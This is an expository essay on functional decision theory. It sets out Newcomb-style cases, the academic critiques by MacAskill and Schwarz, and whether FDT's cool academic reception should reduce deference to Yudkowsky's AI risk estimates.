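# Does academic neglect of functional decision theory count against deferring to Yudkowsky?

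## Functional decision theory and the dispute over deferring to Yudkowsky

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in a 2017 paper. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone computes or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky works outside academia and is better known for his warnings about artificial intelligence. He thinks misaligned AI will almost certainly kill everyone. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares also works. His essays on reasoning brought together the "rationalist" community, which meets mainly on the website LessWrong.

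FDT has many admirers in that community but few among academic decision theorists. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, described this split as long-running in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which he wrote partly because academics had said so little about the theory in public. Another philosopher, Wolfgang Schwarz, refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) to explain why the theory struggles to gain ground in academic philosophy. Schwarz also reports that Yudkowsky regards decision theory as his main area of research. If so, Yudkowsky has not persuaded most specialists in his main field, which raises the question of whether to give his estimates of AI risk less weight.

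### Three theories and two boxes

Decision theorists disagree most sharply about Newcomb's problem. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The agent knows all this and wants as much money as possible.

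| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent compares how much one-boxers and two-boxers get on average. A one-boxer has a 99% chance of $1,000,000, for an average of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. A two-boxer has a 99% chance of $1,000 and a 1% chance of $1,001,000, for an average of $990 + $10,010 = $11,000. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

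But the predictor has already acted, and nothing the agent does now can change what is in the opaque box. If the million is there, taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both yields $1,000 instead of nothing. Two-boxing therefore yields $1,000 more, however likely the agent thinks it is that the million is there.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the first calculation settles the choice. An agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, and learning that one is taking only one box is very good news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), the second calculation settles it. An agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects, and the only effect of also taking the transparent box is an extra $1,000. According to Schwarz, CDT is the most popular of these theories among specialists.

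An FDT agent takes one box, as an EDT agent does, but for a different reason. To be right so often, the predictor presumably used some model of how the agent decides, so the same decision procedure determines both the forecast and the agent's choice. If the procedure yields "one box", it did so in the forecast too, and the opaque box probably contains the million. If it yields "both boxes", the opaque box is probably empty. The FDT agent therefore calculates the same expected payoffs as the EDT agent, $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

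MacAskill gives a compact formal statement of the difference. On each theory the value of an act A is a sum over the possible states of the world S, in which the agent weights the utility of doing A in S by a probability:

- EDT: Σ P(S | A) · U(A, S)
- CDT: Σ P(S \ A) · U(A, S)
- FDT: Σ P(S † A) · U(A, S)

The first is the conditional probability of S given that the agent does A. The second is usually read as the probability that S would come about if the agent were to do A. The third is the probability that S would hold if the algorithm the agent is running were to output A. In Newcomb's problem, if S is the state in which the million is in the box, EDT assigns it a probability of 0.99 for one-boxing and 0.01 for two-boxing. CDT assigns it the same probability for both acts, and FDT again assigns 0.99 and 0.01. The dagger is MacAskill's notation for something that Yudkowsky and Soares left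 partly undefined. Both MacAskill and Schwarz doubt that any proper probability function could fill the role.

CDT and FDT also disagree in cases without a predictor. In a variant Schwarz describes, the police have arrested a woman and her clone, neither of whom cares what happens to the other. If both confess, they get five years each, and if both stay silent, they get one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. Confessing shortens a prisoner's own sentence whatever her clone does, so on CDT each should confess, and each serves five years. On FDT each should stay silent, because the same procedure settles both choices, and each serves one year.

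FDT and EDT agents have made the same choices so far, but they choose differently when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent. Suppose the agent sees the million in the second box. A CDT agent takes both boxes, as before. An EDT agent now does the same, because the choice no longer gives any evidence about what the boxes contain, and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent still takes only the second box. If the agent's decision procedure yielded "both boxes" here, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left the second box empty, so the FDT agent still compares a probable million with a probable thousand, even though the million is visible. On Schwarz's reading, an FDT agent who sees that the second box is empty also takes only that box and gets nothing.

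FDT also differs from EDT in some cases where it agrees with CDT. Suppose a lesion causes both a taste for cigarettes and cancer. Smoking is then evidence of cancer, so on the simplest reading of EDT an agent should abstain. The FDT agent ignores the correlation and smokes, because the lesion is not running or modelling anyone's decision procedure.

Schwarz agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares's starting observation that, when the boxes are transparent, almost everyone who takes one box ends up with $1 million, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000. He denies that this makes one-boxing rational, because anyone actually standing in front of the boxes does better by taking both. Much of the disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by what it gets a person in that situation, or by how people disposed to choose that way tend to fare, including which situations they end up in.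 Most academic decision theorists take their subject to be the first of these.

### Garfinkel's case against extra deference

The dispute over how far to trust Yudkowsky on AI began with his estimates of AI risk, not with functional decision theory. Deferring to someone here means moving your belief or action towards their view because they hold it, beyond what their arguments alone would justify. On 19 June 2022 Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. He had written most of it after Yudkowsky's essay "Death with Dignity" appeared on LessWrong that April. The essay conveyed that humanity was virtually certain to lose control of AI and die, and it frightened many readers.

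Garfinkel thought the essay contained no substantial new argument, and he took the strong reaction as a sign that people were responding to its author. A MIRI employee objected in the comments that Yudkowsky had already written hundreds of thousands of words explaining why he thought the problem was so hard. That is a fair point against the claim that readers were relying on deference alone, though it doesn't show how many of them had read those words. Garfinkel himself put the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage. He feared that too high an estimate would lead people to neglect other risks, make newcomers anxious, and give the whole field a reputation for irrationality.

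He argued that people should defer to Yudkowsky on the size of the risk no more than they would to anyone else who is smart and has thought about it at length. This thesis was narrower than much of the debate it set off, and he still recommended reading Yudkowsky's arguments. He gave six examples to support it.

1. Until at least 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly, by 2010 at the latest, and to lead to human extinction by default.
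2. In 2001 he believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass human beings between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.
3. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he was confident that a few people with modest computing power might hit on some deep insights and produce an AI that improved itself and very quickly transformed the world.
4. By the early 2010s he was treating the arguments for AI risk as close to decisive, with a credence in doom of around 50%, while they still had large gaps.
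5. In the mid-2010s he leaned on "coherence arguments", which draw conclusions about advanced AI from a theorem about consistent preferences, and which later critics thought had few such implications or none.
6. He had not, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly taken this mixed record into account.

Garfinkel called only the first two positions clear-cut, and both date from Yudkowsky's youth. Commenters disagreed sharply about the rest. Gwern Branwen, a writer who had followed Yudkowsky's work since about 2003, was amazed that anyone could think a decade of deep learning favoured Hanson. Another commenter still endorsed the third, fourth and fifth positions, and asked why Yudkowsky should admit errors he did not believe he had made. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but disputed Garfinkel's whole view of what deference is for.

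After some days of this discussion, Garfinkel added a long comment on what he would change in the post. His main concession was about its thesis. Yudkowsky had thought about AI risk for longer than perhaps anyone and had developed many of the original arguments, and both are reasons to give his estimates extra weight. Garfinkel believed that Yudkowsky's poor predictions at least cancelled out these reasons, but he admitted that he had done little to weigh one against the other and that readers could fairly call his central claim under-supported. He thought he should have presented the post as some evidence about how reliable the estimates are.

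He also regretted not explaining where the examples came from. He had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the first cases that came to mind. He labelled them "cherry-picked" because he doubted he could show they were representative. That word was in the heading above the examples from the start, though readers sometimes think he conceded it under criticism. He was now unsure enough about coherence arguments to consider dropping that example. He still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

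### Where the argument from reception comes in

None of the six examples concerns FDT. The fifth comes closest, since the theorem behind coherence arguments belongs to expected utility theory, but followers of CDT, EDT and FDT all maximise expected utility and disagree only about which probabilities to use. No one who commented on the Effective Altruism Forum post up to May 2024 raised FDT's standing among academics. Two commenters mentioned Yudkowsky's kind of decision theory, or his thinking about decision theory, in passing and favourably. One listed "logical decision theory", which includes FDT, among the LessWrong ideas they had found true and important. The other, Ngo, after a long exchange about how to divide influence among experts who disagree, joked that they had ended up needing a theory of ideal cooperative decision-making, and that Yudkowsky was probably the person he would trust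 most on that. Garfinkel himself wrote in a footnote that some people were too dismissive of Yudkowsky because they gave too much weight to his lack of conventional credentials.

The closest parallel in the thread is a dispute over the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. One commenter counted it against Yudkowsky that he had treated the interpretation as obviously correct, when Scott Aaronson, an expert sympathetic to both the interpretation and Yudkowsky, thought him too sure of it. A former professional physicist replied that Yudkowsky's conclusions had repeatedly matched his own. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the example belonged in a track record, because nothing had happened since that could settle who was right. FDT has the same problem. A forecast of nanotechnology by 2010 could be checked once 2010 arrived, but no event will ever reveal the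 right number of boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, so specialist opinion is one of the few outside checks available.

People have made the argument from FDT's reception elsewhere. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, one round of a long exchange between two bloggers, makes it openly. Its author knew of no academic decision theorist who accepted FDT, and held that someone who disagrees with 99.9% of the people who seriously study a topic should suspect their own reasoning. Philosophers call such disagreement higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has reasoned rather than about the topic itself. MacAskill and Schwarz also mention that academics have been cool towards FDT, but neither rests his case on it. Both criticise the theory directly, and Schwarz carefully separates the reasons it has not caught on from the reasons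 he thinks it false.

Giving Yudkowsky's AI estimates less weight because of that reception is justified only if two things are true. First, the reception must be evidence that FDT is a poor theory or that Yudkowsky was more confident in it than was justified. Either could be true without the other, since people can hold a bad theory tentatively or be far too sure of one that specialists later accept. Second, his being wrong about Newcomb's problem, or too certain of being right, must be evidence about how reliable his estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone is.

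## The case that the reception counts against him

A reader who cannot judge decision theory can still look at how specialists have received FDT. Hardly any specialists accept it, though they know the rival theories and the standard test cases, yet Yudkowsky remains sure of it. Confident outsiders more often overrate their own reasoning than see something that almost everyone trained in the subject has missed, though he may be an exception. If he has overrated his reasoning here, the reader should be warier of taking his word on other questions where they cannot check the argument, such as the chance that AI will kill everyone.

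This argument is much stronger if specialists have examined FDT and can explain what is wrong with it than if most of them have never read about it.

### Who makes the argument

On 27 August 2023 a blogger who writes as omnizoid, and who had been a devoted reader of Yudkowsky as a teenager, published *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong*. He listed three "critical errors", the second of which was FDT. The others were Yudkowsky's treatment of a famous argument that consciousness is not physical, and his near-certainty that pigs are not conscious. Omnizoid also drew on Garfinkel's list of failed predictions, but went further than Garfinkel by concluding that Yudkowsky does not deserve significant deference on any subject.

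Omnizoid admitted that he knew much less about decision theory than about consciousness, and his section on FDT is mostly quotations from Schwarz and MacAskill, so it adds little independent judgement to theirs. The section also doesn't quote anything from Yudkowsky to show how sure he was of FDT. The quotations in which he scorns people who disagree with him come from the sections on consciousness. Yudkowsky replied to the first of those sections but declined to answer the rest in detail, saying that omnizoid had opened with personal attacks before supporting them.

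Omnizoid then invited people to debate him about FDT, and another blogger, Heighn, accepted that September in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*. When omnizoid reported that people who knew decision theory treated FDT with "derision and laughter", Heighn answered that they should write up a critique. Omnizoid replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that some had, and named MacAskill. A commenter asked who the others were and what they had said, and suspected that they had first heard of FDT from omnizoid, who already thought it was bad. Omnizoid replied that his point was about experts in general, not his friends in particular.

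A post of 29 June 2026, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, renewed the charge. Its author borrows the blogger Scott Alexander's rule of thumb that a mainstream consensus is usually wrong when it avoids engaging with a critic, and usually right when its members write papers explaining the critic's mistake. The author thinks academics' treatment of FDT has been closer to the second case. That is generous to the academics, because the two critiques the author recommends are both blog posts, and MacAskill apologised that his was sloppier than a philosophy paper.

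The author makes a stronger point in saying that academics already knew of similar ideas. Schwarz found that FDT closely resembles the philosopher Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and a proposal in David Gauthier's book *Morals by Agreement*, neither of which Yudkowsky and Soares mentioned. Specialists could therefore have had a considered view of this kind of theory without reading Yudkowsky. But this also means that a few academics have defended theories close to FDT, so the idea behind it has more academic support than a count of FDT's own supporters suggests.

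### How many academics accept FDT

The 2026 post originally jokingly put the number of academic decision theorists who accept FDT at one, referring to Ben Levinstein. The author has since edited the post to say that Levinstein does not accept the theory and that they think the number is "literally zero". That figure is the author's impression, not the result of a count.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* (2020), by Levinstein and Soares, presented FDT in the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, as a theory that solves counterexamples to both CDT and EDT. So FDT has a published academic defence, and Levinstein, a professional philosopher, thought it worth developing. But he still doesn't accept it, which fits the claim that specialists who understand the theory tend not to be persuaded.

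Surveys of opinion on Newcomb's problem give only indirect evidence of support for FDT. The PhilPapers survey asks philosophers whether they would take one box or two, but those who choose one box may accept EDT instead. A question about transparent boxes would be a better test, because FDT recommends taking one box there, while CDT and EDT recommend taking both.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of the 2026 post disputed who counts as an expert. The reader claimed that many of the most accomplished philosophers now do some of their work at AI companies or independent research organisations, and that a significant share of them accept some form of FDT, but gave no names or figures. If the claim is right, it changes the result for philosophers in general but not for academic decision theorists.

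FDT probably does have few supporters, since MacAskill, Schwarz and Levinstein's own position all suggest this. It is much less clear how many specialists have studied the theory. Someone who has rejected FDT after careful thought and someone who has never heard of it both count as non-supporters, but only the first provides evidence against it. The quality of the published objections therefore matters more than the number of supporters.

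### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's main objection rests on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what state the world is in and what each act would yield should choose the act that yields the most. He regards this as a basic constraint on any decision theory and describes a case, Bomb, in which FDT violates it.

An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left is free, but Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent's choice and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted Right. Her error rate was one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she had predicted Right and so planted the bomb. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so the choice cannot affect anyone's future behaviour.

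| | Bomb in Left | No bomb in Left |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Burn to death | Lose nothing |
| Take Right | Lose $100 | Lose $100 |

The agent knows that the bomb is there, so under CDT and EDT only the first column matters, and the agent should pay the $100. An FDT agent considers what would have happened if the procedure yielded "Left" in this situation. The simulation would have yielded "Left" too, and there would almost certainly be no bomb. Let D be the amount of money whose loss the agent would consider as bad as burning to death. The expected losses are then:

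- If the procedure yields "Left": 10⁻²⁴ × D
- If the procedure yields "Right": $100

Left has the lower expected loss unless D is more than $10²⁶, so the FDT agent takes Left and burns.

The best reply came from Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher and self-described supporter of FDT, in a comment on MacAskill's post. Demski judges a choice by its expected utility under the probabilities that held before the agent saw the bomb. The predictor's stated error rate implies that agents disposed to take Left will almost never find a bomb there. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, about one burns and the rest each save $100. Demski compares critics of FDT to a gambler who accepts a bet at overwhelmingly favourable odds, loses, and calls the bet irrational. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should specify how agents come to be in it and score them on how they do under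 that whole process.

MacAskill had seen the proposal in draft and answered it with an example. Suppose someone expects to prefer an avocado sandwich to a hummus one, then tastes both and prefers hummus. Avocado is the better choice according to the prior, but they should obviously take the hummus. Demski replied that the prior should be used to judge policies, which are rules for what to do given what one learns. The best policy is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to prefer, which gives the right answer in this case. Judging policies doesn't help with Bomb, where the best policy by the prior still requires the agent to take Left after seeing the bomb.

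Demski's reply does show that the FDT agent has not simply blundered, because the agent is maximising a well-defined quantity. He and MacAskill disagree about whether that quantity should matter to someone who already knows how the bet came out. Demski's gambling analogy is weakest here, because the agent in Bomb can still pay $100 to avoid the bomb, whereas a gambler who has lost has no further choice to make.

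Another commenter noticed that MacAskill had not specified what the simulated agent sees. If it sees an empty Left box, it will take Left. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor has made a rare mistake, and she can take Right without affecting the prediction. If the simulated agent also sees a bomb, the real agent cannot be sure that she isn't the simulation. Even so, a purely selfish agent would take Right, because a simulation will end no matter what it chooses, while a real person who takes Left dies. The commenter favoured updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT, but conceded that it cannot accommodate this kind of selfishness, which humans plausibly have. So even on this supporter's view, a version of Bomb succeeds as an objection to using such theories for people.

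### Blackmail and an unlucky father

Schwarz makes a similar objection with lower stakes. Someone has a secret that would ruin them, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and the victim is certain never to be in this position again. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers mostly leave people alone if they can foresee a refusal. Schwarz replies that the victim is already being blackmailed and can no longer choose not to be.

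One of Schwarz's commenters objected that an FDT agent would pay if the blackmailer made enough mistakes. Suppose the blackmailer always targets people who would pay, and has a probability q of targeting someone who would refuse. If paying costs $1 and ruin costs $100,000, someone disposed to refuse loses q × $100,000 on average, which is less than $1 only if q is below 1 in 100,000. Above that rate, refusing is the worse policy. Schwarz accepted that FDT's advice depends on the error rate, but he needs only one case in which the rate is low enough. He also never claimed to have refuted FDT this way. He would call refusing insane, Yudkowsky and Soares would call paying irrational, and neither side can prove its view from neutral premises.

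Another of his cases is meant to show that FDT agents can do worse even over a whole life. A man is sure having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. An FDT agent therefore has children and is miserable, while a CDT agent has none and is content.

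Heighn objected that the case is unfair because it punishes the man for following FDT and not for anything he chooses. Omnizoid replied that the man could have followed CDT. Heighn answered that the man was choosing whether to have children, not which decision theory to follow. A commenter on Schwarz's post objected that the father's existence did not depend on his decision in the way the son's does, so the two men were not facing the same choice. Schwarz replied that he had only supposed the son had reason to think they were. He was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see FDT properly applied to the case, which would require a precise version of the theory.

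### When two processes run the same function

An FDT agent has to work out what else would be different if its decision procedure had a different output. But the procedure is a mathematical function, and its output for a given input is as fixed as the sum of two numbers. Schwarz observes that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Suppose the procedure in fact yields "one box". Then it is true that the opaque box would have been empty if the procedure had yielded "both boxes", but it is equally true that the box would have contained a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledged that they had no account of how to reason from such impossible suppositions, and left the question as an open problem.

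MacAskill also questions what determines whether two physical processes run the same function. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. The two machines compute different things if the sign means "negative" abroad, but the same thing in different notation if it means "positive" there. MacAskill thinks nothing about the machines themselves settles which description is correct. The same would be true of an agent and a predictor's simulation, so whether an FDT agent should take one box would depend on an arbitrary choice of how to read the symbols.

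A reader of the 2026 post proposed that two programs are relevantly the same if working out the output of one helps to work out the output of the other. An agent who can prove that translating a program into another notation never changes its behaviour can then infer that a translated twin will make the same choice. This seems a good answer for exact copies and translations, but most predictors would use cruder methods. In one of MacAskill's examples, the predictor knows only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading, an FDT agent takes both boxes here. Demski was willing to accept that, but MacAskill thought it removed much of FDT's appeal, because the case for taking one box never seemed to depend on how the predictor made the forecast.

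FDT's defenders could instead have the agent ask what to expect on learning that the procedure yields a certain output. The 2026 post shows why this repair fails. In the smoking case, learning that one's own procedure yields "smoke" is evidence of having the lesion, so the agent should abstain. FDT's supporters criticise EDT for giving the same advice. FDT needs a link between procedures that is stronger than correlation but doesn't require them to be identical, and it has no account of that link.

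Demski conceded that this difficulty would seem damning if any other theory could avoid it. He doubts that any can, because if the physical world is ultimately mathematical, a CDT agent who imagines acting differently is also imagining a mathematical impossibility. Schwarz rejects the comparison, since the leading versions of CDT only require an agent to imagine an ordinary situation in which they choose something else. Those versions are also vague in places, such as on which imagined situation is closest to the real one, but this doesn't affect their advice in Newcomb's problem. FDT's vagueness does affect its advice there whenever the predictor uses anything less than an exact copy of the agent. This objection is stronger than Bomb because it doesn't rely on intuitions about a far-fetched case and FDT's supporters accept most of it.

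### How confident Yudkowsky and Soares were

What Yudkowsky and Soares claimed for FDT is better evidence of overconfidence than the theory's incompleteness, which they acknowledged. MacAskill collects passages in which they write that FDT "maximizes agents' utility more reliably than CDT or EDT", and that it appears to be superior in all "fair" dilemmas, while admitting in a footnote that they cannot define which dilemmas are fair. Schwarz could find no independent standard by which the claim was true. He also thought that their criticisms of CDT and EDT were largely unoriginal, superficial or mistaken, and that they had ignored almost all the detailed versions of CDT. Someone who declares an incomplete theory better than its rivals without engaging with the best versions of those rivals is probably too sure of it.

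Demski partly defends the paper. He understood FDT as a deliberately vague umbrella term for a family of theories, and thought the claim of superior performance could be made precise for UDT in a simple class of games. But he agreed that the paper "dropped the ball" by not including such a class of games.

A more ambitious defence is that Yudkowsky and the academics are answering different questions. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, omnizoid's first reply in the debate, relies on Schwarz's distinction between the kind of person who does best and the act that is rational. MacAskill makes the same distinction with an analogy from chess, where checkmate determines who has won but doesn't help a player choose an opening move. He thinks a follower of CDT can consistently hold that betraying one's partner is the right act in a prisoner's dilemma and that it is better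 to be the sort of person who cooperates. Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lives by following FDT in a world like ours, though he would prefer to build a CDT agent that cares about others.

If FDT were only advice about what sort of agent to be or to build, specialists could reject it as a criterion of rational choice without showing that Yudkowsky had made any mistake. But its defenders do not usually limit it in this way. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, holds that what sort of agent to be and what to do in a given situation are the same question. Omnizoid tested this with a predictor who creates only those people she foresees cutting off their own legs. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #5*, accepted that an FDT agent who already exists should still cut off their legs, because the agent's procedure also ran in the predictor's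 head when she was deciding whom to create. Yudkowsky and Soares called FDT "a more useful and general theory of rational choice" and set it against CDT and EDT. That is a claim about the question academic decision theorists study, so their judgement of it is relevant evidence.

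## The case that the reception reflects publishing norms and incentives

FDT's supporters can explain its reception without conceding that specialists have judged it inadequate. Journals reject nearly all submissions. Philosophers may be asking a different question from AI researchers, MIRI may have presented its ideas badly, and some of the people best placed to judge those ideas may no longer work in universities. Each explanation, if true, makes the reception weaker evidence against the theory, but some also make Yudkowsky look more overconfident.

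### A rejection and a publication

Yudkowsky and Soares's paper came fairly close to publication. Schwarz recounts in *On Functional Decision Theory* that it had already gone through one round of revisions when he refereed it. He advised the journal to accept a resubmission after major changes, but the editors rejected it. He found their decision understandable, though he thought a few more rounds would probably have made the paper publishable.

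A commenter on omnizoid's 2023 post, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, thought Schwarz's critique reflected well on Yudkowsky and Soares, mainly because such a well-qualified philosopher considered their paper potentially publishable. The top journals reject more than 95% of submissions, and the commenter had never heard of a non-academic getting into one without an academic co-author. He was no ally of Yudkowsky, whose confidence in AI doom he called "genuinely crazy". Omnizoid was unimpressed, because a friend of his had published five or six papers by the second year of an undergraduate degree. The commenter looked up the friend's record and judged most of the journals mediocre. He also thought it much harder to get a new fundamental theory past a good referee than a small technical point.

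When journals reject this many papers, a single rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad. Suppose one submission in ten is good, and a journal accepts 15% of the good papers and 3% of the rest, or about 4% overall. A rejection then lowers the odds that a paper is good by only about an eighth, while an acceptance multiplies them by five. These figures are invented, but any very selective journal will show the same pattern. The fate of Yudkowsky and Soares's paper is therefore weaker evidence than a leading journal's later acceptance of another paper on FDT.

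That paper, Levinstein and Soares's *Cheating Death in Damascus*, argues that CDT and EDT each fail in a case where the right answer should be uncontroversial. The argument against CDT begins with an agent in Damascus. Death tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo, and she values her life at $1,000. Death chose his city yesterday by perfectly predicting where she would be, and she dies if they are in the same city. She will die whatever she does, so paying to flee wastes a dollar.

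A CDT agent struggles to reach this conclusion. If she is 90% sure that she will stay, she thinks Death is probably in Damascus. Fleeing is then worth 0.9 × $1,000 − $1 = $899, and staying only 0.1 × $1,000 = $100. But as she becomes more inclined to flee, she becomes more confident that Death is in Aleppo, and staying starts to look better. On a version of CDT that the philosopher James Joyce developed, she stops deliberating when both options look equally good, which happens when she is 50.05% sure of staying. She may then do either, so she will sometimes pay a dollar to flee to Aleppo and die there. An FDT agent reasons that Death will be wherever her decision procedure sends her, so she stays and saves the dollar.

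In the case against EDT, an agent receives a letter from an honest and accurate predictor who knows whether her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. The predictor writes that he sent the letter because exactly one of two things is true: the house is sound and she will pay him $1,000 on reading the letter, or it has termites and she will not pay. Under EDT she should pay, because paying would be strong evidence that the house is sound. The table shows what each kind of agent loses if the predictor makes no mistakes.

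| | House has termites | House is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Disposed to pay | $1,000,000 (no letter) | $1,000 (letter) |
| Disposed to refuse | $1,000,000 (letter) | Nothing (no letter) |

Paying doesn't affect whether a house has termites, and people disposed to pay lose an extra $1,000 when their houses are sound. CDT and FDT agents both refuse. FDT is thus the only one of the three theories that gives what Levinstein and Soares consider the right answer for the right reason in both cases. They leave FDT's two main gaps to future work: how to reason from impossible suppositions and how to measure the similarity of algorithms.

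In *New paper* (2017), MIRI said that an early version of Levinstein and Soares's paper showed FDT outperforming all earlier theories in every problem the paper considers. That version's abstract called the counterexamples to CDT and EDT "fatal". Levinstein and Soares had dropped that word from the abstract by the time the *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper in May 2020.

The publication is good evidence that FDT deserves discussion, but much weaker evidence that it is true. Schwarz says that the arguments in published papers rarely convince him. It is also hard to say how much credit Yudkowsky should get for a paper he did not write, since Levinstein and Soares describe FDT as the product of largely unpublished discussions among several collaborators.

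Schwarz denies that the earlier paper failed because its authors were outsiders or had broken an obscure academic convention. He expects a philosophy paper to make a significant point, be clearly written, be correctly situated in the literature, and support its claims with coherent arguments. He thought this paper made a significant point but fell short on the other three.

Schwarz's main complaint about clarity was that Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to switch between two definitions of FDT. In much of the paper they suggest that an agent should take one box because, if she did, she would find a million in it. Schwarz pointed out that this would make FDT a version of CDT with unusual views about what would happen if someone acted differently. Elsewhere they ask what would be the case if FDT recommended taking one box. The two questions have different answers in the blackmail case, because if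 FDT recommended refusing, the agent would mostly not be blackmailed at all. Yudkowsky and Soares also claimed that Joyce's theorem, which derives CDT from basic constraints on preference, carries over straightforwardly to FDT. Schwarz thought FDT broke the theorem's first two conditions. Faults like these could get a professor's paper rejected too, and Schwarz kept them separate from his reasons for thinking the theory wrong.

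The later paper fits his account. Levinstein, a professional philosopher, co-wrote it, and it credits earlier work by Wolfgang Spohn, Christopher Meacham and David Gauthier. Yudkowsky and Soares had not mentioned Gauthier. Levinstein's university post may also have helped. The manuscript hides its references to the authors' own work, presumably for anonymous review, but any referee who searched for the title could have found MIRI's announcement. Still, nothing in either paper's history points to bias against outsiders.

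In his 2023 debate about FDT, omnizoid argued that professional philosophers have a huge incentive to produce original work, so someone would have endorsed FDT if it were any good. A reader replied that so few people work on Newcomb's problem that we shouldn't expect them to have found every good idea. The reader compared this work to ordinal analysis, a small branch of mathematical logic in which an amateur had recently produced a significant result.

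Levinstein got a good publication out of FDT, which counts against the idea that philosophers' careers depend on ignoring it. But philosophers gain little by refuting a theory that exists mainly on websites, and MacAskill and Schwarz both published their criticisms informally. Silence before 2020 is therefore weak evidence that philosophers had considered FDT and rejected it. Since then, critics have had an article in a leading journal to respond to.

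A few academics have taken the theory up. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, list it with Meacham's theory among the alternatives to EDT that also recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* is the most constructive response. It follows CDT but tries to solve the problem that FDT asks agents to suppose impossible things. The supposition is impossible when it is about the particular function that an agent runs. But "my decision algorithm" can also mean whichever algorithm she runs, just as "the president" can mean whoever holds the office. She can then suppose that she runs a different one, which is possible.

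Kocurek thinks this reading suits most people, who don't know what algorithm they run, and that it still gives FDT's advice in the standard cases. The difficulty arises again for an AI that can read its own source code. Kocurek thinks it can be solved there too, but that it's still an open question which solution to choose. Kocurek still prefers CDT, but this assessment is more hopeful than Schwarz's or MacAskill's.

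### Judging acts and designing agents

In 2019 Buck Shlegeris, then at MIRI, took questions from readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader quoted an interview with Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, who had said that nobody had written up the decision theories circulating among AI researchers as rigorously as CDT and EDT. Greaves was unsure whether they were a genuine competitor. The reader asked for either examples of academic decision theorists who were excited by MIRI's research or a convincing explanation of the systemic failure that kept them away.

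Shlegeris named no such academics and said he was not sure what was going on. He had read MacAskill and Schwarz and felt he understood their objections. They did not persuade him, though he found it "tricky" to disagree with the most obvious experts. He guessed that Schwarz's complaints about neglected literature were "completely legitimate". His main explanation was that academics are less interested in which decision theory would produce good outcomes if someone built an intelligent agent to use it. Paul Christiano had said something similar in an interview. Shlegeris suspected that Christiano was being too charitable, and wondered whether critics of MIRI's theories would agree that nobody should build a CDT agent.

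Ben Garfinkel, who three years later wrote the post on deferring to Yudkowsky, replied that he was one such critic and did agree. He was fairly sympathetic to CDT, but did not want anyone to build an AI that always did what CDT recommends. He distinguished a criterion, which says what makes a decision rational, from a decision procedure, the process an agent uses to decide. CDT as a criterion can recommend against using CDT as a procedure. Suppose an engineer is building a robot that will face Newcomb's problem, and the predictor will inspect its program first. Programming the robot to take one box will cause the predictor to put in the million, so an engineer who accepts CDT should do that. Many philosophers say something similar about utilitarianism, which may be the right standard for actions even if people do more good by not constantly calculating utilities.

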